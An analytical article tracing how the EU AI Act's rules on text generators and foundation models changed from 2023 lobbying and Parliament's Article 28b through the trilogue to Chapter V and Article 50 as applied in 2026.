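Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI in 2023 that members of the European Parliament had declared by 12 October. Of these, 225 took place before the June vote. Two-thirds of the total, 185, were with companies and trade associations, compared with 56 per cent from 2019 to 2022. About one in ten were with civil society groups. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven of these, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

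The figures come from meeting records that Parltrack collected. The Observatory counted a meeting as being about AI if its title or the field for related matters mentioned artificial intelligence or a similar phrase, in any language. It then used public information to classify the lobbyists as industry, trade associations, civil society, academia or public bodies, and left the category blank if it found nothing. The count therefore misses undeclared meetings and those with vague descriptions. It also includes meetings about AI that had nothing to do with the AI Act.

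The records list who met MEPs, but not what they discussed. The public can request minutes of the Commission's meetings under freedom of information rules, but not minutes of individual MEPs' meetings. The peak in March may not reflect lobbying over the text-generation entry, because companies had another new reason to seek meetings that month. The co-rapporteurs presented their proposals for general-purpose AI on 14 March, according to Fortune.

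Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying appears to have succeeded, because Parliament then adopted lighter duties for these systems. The Observatory is openly hostile to the companies' influence. Its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine* accuses them of "covert defanging", and *Byte by byte* compares them with the tobacco industry. This hostility is no reason to reject its figures, since it explains how it counted. But the adoption of lighter duties after the meetings does not show that the meetings changed the text. The co-rapporteurs also faced Voss's objection, a deadlocked negotiation and criticism from academics that a list of uses did not suit general-purpose models.

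Van Sparrentak, an MEP, told the Observatory that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT to her, assured her that it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility". She said members of Microsoft's ethics team, whom she met in March, wanted voluntary commitments instead of mandatory ones. Her account does not mention the text-generation entry, and these requests could apply to any rules for AI models.

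## How the high-risk entry gave way to rules for foundation models

On 14 March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed rules for general-purpose AI. The text-generation entry had depended on what a provider intended its system to write, but the new proposal applied to any system with a wide enough range of uses. By June a revised version had become Article 28b of Parliament's position, which no longer included the text-generation entry.

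### From the March proposal to the June vote

The March proposal defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. Fortune, relying on Euractiv's reporting, wrote that this would "very much cover" GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same day. OpenAI would have had to submit GPT-4 to external audits of its performance, predictability, safety and interpretability (how far people can understand why it produces a given output), look for biases in its training data, and document any risks it could not reduce. A company that substantially modified a general-purpose AI system would have counted as the provider of a high-risk system, so the co-rapporteurs had not yet dropped the high-risk category for general-purpose AI.

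Tudorache had changed his mind quickly. In February he told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. The article doesn't mention that his draft that month contained an entry on text generators. He may have thought of the entry as one item in a list rather than a policy on generative AI.

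Outside pressure grew over the next few weeks. An open letter from an organisation backed by Elon Musk called for a six-month pause in AI development, but Parliament's negotiators rejected the idea, according to Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023). Hendrix (2023), in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk*, describes a more practical demand from a group of researchers, including some from the AI Now Institute and the Mozilla Foundation. Like Helberger and Diakopoulos, they wanted duties to begin with the model's developer. They also warned against rules aimed only at chatbots and language models, a scope that was still broader than that of the text-generation entry.

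On 17 April, twelve MEPs working on the Act published their own letter. They agreed with parts of the Musk-backed letter and asked world leaders to hold a summit on advanced AI. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reports that they wanted rules for AI tools beyond those the Act explicitly treated as high-risk. The same day, Benifei and Tudorache proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material they used to train generative systems.

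Two days later, a meeting meant to confirm Parliament's agreement turned into a technical discussion of general-purpose AI. According to Euractiv, the draft now treated foundation models separately from other general-purpose AI and gave them stricter rules. The committees postponed their 26 April vote. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes the delay to ChatGPT and similar systems.

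On 26 April Table.Media reported, citing negotiating circles, that the co-rapporteurs had deleted the entry from Annex III. They may have done so days or weeks earlier. Euractiv reported that the political groups reached a deal on 27 April and agreed not to table alternative amendments, although the EPP kept some freedom on biometric identification. The two committees approved the text on 11 May. The full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the vote summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

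The European Parliament's adopted amendments, published in the Official Journal as *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), added no entry for text generation to Annex III. They did add systems meant to influence voters and the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, according to Parliament's summary of the committee report. A program built to write election propaganda could therefore still be high-risk because of its purpose, whether or not its text passed as human.

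### Explanations for the deletion

Press accounts of those weeks do not quote either co-rapporteur on why they deleted the entry. The closest to a stated reason comes from Svenja Hahn, the Renew negotiator, who told Reuters that people inside and outside Parliament had called for "a ban or classifying ChatGPT as high-risk". She said the compromise was "innovation-friendly" because it set transparency and quality requirements for such models instead of classifying them as high-risk.

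Hahn's remark shows that at least one negotiator saw the absence of a high-risk label as a gain. But she was describing the whole compromise on models, not the entry in particular, and Benifei and Tudorache may not have shared her motive.

The reasons for deleting the entry have to be inferred. Most likely, its drawbacks had come to outweigh its benefits. A duty on every foundation model would cover GPT-4 regardless of the purpose OpenAI stated for it, and would end the argument over whether ChatGPT met the entry's conditions. Axel Voss had objected to the entry, and the co-rapporteurs needed a text that all the main groups could support. Tudorache told Reuters he was "positively surprised" at how easily members agreed on the model rules, which fits this account, though he was not talking about the deletion. Industry lobbying may also have played a part, but the chronology alone cannot show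 how much.

### What Article 28b required

Out-Law News' *MEPs’ EU AI Act proposals focus on ‘foundation models’* shows that Parliament defined a foundation model in almost the same words as the March proposal had used for general-purpose AI. The main change was from "system" to "model". ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on a model such as GPT-4. Article 28b therefore placed duties on the developer before anyone had turned the model into a product.

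Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the Commission's and Council's drafts. The duties resembled those for high-risk systems in several respects, but Article 28b left out the formal approval procedure and the controls on day-to-day operation.

| | High-risk system | Foundation model under Article 28b |
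|---|---|---|
| What brings the duties into play | The use the provider intends | The model's broad training and range of tasks |
| Risks | Identify and reduce them | Identify and reduce them, and document those that remain |
| Training data | Relevant, representative and checked for errors | Suitable sources, with checks for bias |
| Documentation, quality management and public registration | Required | Required |
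| Conformity assessment and CE mark | Required | Not required |
| Human oversight and automatic logging | Required | Not required |

Developers also had to test their models for performance, predictability and cybersecurity, and to limit energy use. According to Out-Law News, a foundation model was high-risk only if someone integrated it directly into a high-risk system. A bank that built a model into software for deciding on loans would have had to meet the high-risk requirements for that software.

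Providers of generative models also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, train the model with adequate safeguards against producing illegal content, and publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data. The safeguards could not override freedom of expression, a point negotiators settled only in the last days before the April deal. Companies that adapted a foundation model into a generative system had the same extra duties, according to Pingen in the European criminal-law journal eucrim.

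The copyright duty was less strict than Voss's proposal to require rights holders' permission, which other negotiators thought too restrictive for a young industry. The summary it required would not have told every author whether a model had been trained on their books, but the law firm Goodwin (2023) thought it could benefit rights holders.

Article 28b was in some ways broader than the deleted entry. It covered image models as well as text models, included open-source models, and had no exception for reviewed content. In *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, Fieldfisher called the duties "extremely far-reaching and complex" and thought that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to leave the market immediately if the duties had already been in force. Fieldfisher did not account for the time a new law usually gives companies to adapt. The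 maximum fine would have been €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. Parliament set the same ceiling for most breaches of the high-risk rules.

Article 28b defined generative AI partly by its ability to produce "complex text", a phrase that had appeared in the 2022 and February 2023 entries. The drafters probably reused it, but they left out the tests of whether the text had limited human input and falsely appeared to be human work. They also did little about the problem that had led to the first entry. The new disclosure duty protected people talking to a chatbot but not people reading an article it had written. Parliament extended the deepfake labelling duty to text, but only to text that depicted people saying or doing things they had not said or done, so a machine-written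 article about a city's budget would usually have needed no label.

### The trilogue and the final chapter on models

When the trilogue began, the Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose systems, while Parliament's Article 28b covered the foundation models on which those systems are built. Euractiv reported that the Spanish presidency, negotiating for the Council, circulated a draft in early November 2023 that put the most powerful models in a separate "high-impact" category.

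Some governments thought even this went too far. Deutsch (2023) reports in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT* that France and Germany opposed rules they said would handicap local companies, and names France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha as the start-ups at stake. Italy joined them that month in a paper proposing codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding duties. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly for regulating products rather than the models behind them, much as Microsoft had in March. The companies had lost that argument in Parliament, and governments now took it up in the Council.

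The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets out the presidency's compromise of 28 November. The presidency told member states that the compromise contained "only very limited obligations". All providers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document them, help downstream companies understand them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers would also have to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software could detect that they were artificial.

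A second tier applied to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The draft presumed that a model had such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU could also fall into this tier. Providers of these models would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. They could show that they complied by following an approved code of practice.

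The draft also kept part of the Council's approach. If a deployer could use a general-purpose system directly for a high-risk purpose, the system's provider would have to list such uses and meet requirements that the Commission would specify later. The final Act has no such duty. Instead, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system, which is close to what Hacker and colleagues had recommended.

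The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023) shows that by 6 December the negotiators had a version that exempted open-source models from most of the duties unless they posed systemic risk. They reached a political agreement two days later, after more than 33 hours of talks that week. The duties for systemic-risk models, which Deutsch described as a voluntary code of conduct, are binding in the final Act, and only the code is voluntary.

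Parliament approved the agreed Act on 13 March 2024. The European Parliament (2024) text expressly replaces the amendments of June 2023, so Article 28b never became law. Chapter V of the Act, on general-purpose AI models, took its place. It requires all providers of these models to document them, inform downstream companies, respect copyright and summarise their training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. It does not include Parliament's earlier requirements for a quality management system and public registration.

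Under the Act, only providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate their models and reduce the risks. The Act is therefore considerably less strict than Article 28b for smaller models. But the negotiators lowered the computing threshold for systemic risk to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the November figure, which brought more models into that category.

### The February exception and Article 50(4)

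Article 50(4) of the final Act also covers published AI text, and its exemption closely resembles the exception in the February 2023 entry. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public "on matters of public interest" must disclose that the text is artificial, unless the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

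Under the February 2023 text, human review would have exempted a whole system, and only if people used it "exclusively" for reviewed content. Article 50(4) instead exempts each reviewed publication. A newspaper editor who checks an article drafted with ChatGPT can therefore publish it without a label, even if other users don't check theirs. This removes Hacker and colleagues' objection that providers would bear the duties while users decided whether the exception applied. A publisher who doesn't qualify for the exemption also only has to add a label, whereas a provider under the February text would have faced all the high-risk duties.

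Legal liability alone is no longer enough for the exemption, since someone must hold editorial responsibility. Novels need no exception, because they are rarely published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The troll farm that Hacker and colleagues describe could still use the exemption if it reviewed its posts and openly accepted editorial responsibility.

No published account of the negotiations traces Article 50(4) back to the February entry, and Parliament's June 2023 position, which came between the two texts, contained no exemption for human review. It is plausible that someone returned to the earlier language, because the wording is similar and Benifei and Tudorache negotiated both texts. But editorial responsibility is an established idea in European media law, and negotiators who wanted to exempt newspapers could have arrived at it independently.

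### The rules in force in late 2026

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission alone enforces it, through its AI Office, and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

In March 2025, before the code of practice for these providers was finished, Benifei and other MEPs who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible. They complained that the draft made the assessment of many risks to fundamental rights and democracy "entirely voluntary", according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The risks they listed included foreign interference and electoral manipulation, which are close to the disinformation campaigns that the co-rapporteurs had hoped to limit with the February entry. The final code, published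 that July, requires signatories to address only four named risks in every case, including harmful manipulation, though they should also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. The AI Office is still working out the details with signatories. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, describes a July 2026 meeting on how providers could monitor how people use their models after release.

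The high-risk rules are taking longer to come into effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the list of systems in Annex III, which still has no entry for text generation. If the proposed entry had survived on the same timetable, its duties would not yet apply.

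The same regulation strengthened the AI Office's control over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT. The Office alone now supervises these systems, with some exceptions, such as systems for critical infrastructure. It can demand access to a system, inspect company premises and impose fines.

Article 50 came into application on 2 August 2026, with one extra period for older systems.

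| Part of Article 50 | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers must ensure people know they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| 50(3) | Deployers must tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 |
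| 50(4) | Deployers must label deepfakes and unreviewed AI text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and a voluntary code covers marking generated content, according to the law firm Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Article 50(2) exempts tools that only assist with standard editing, which should cover much of what Grammarly does. It does not exempt text that a human reviews, so OpenAI must mark ChatGPT's text even when a newspaper editor will check it and publish it without a visible label.
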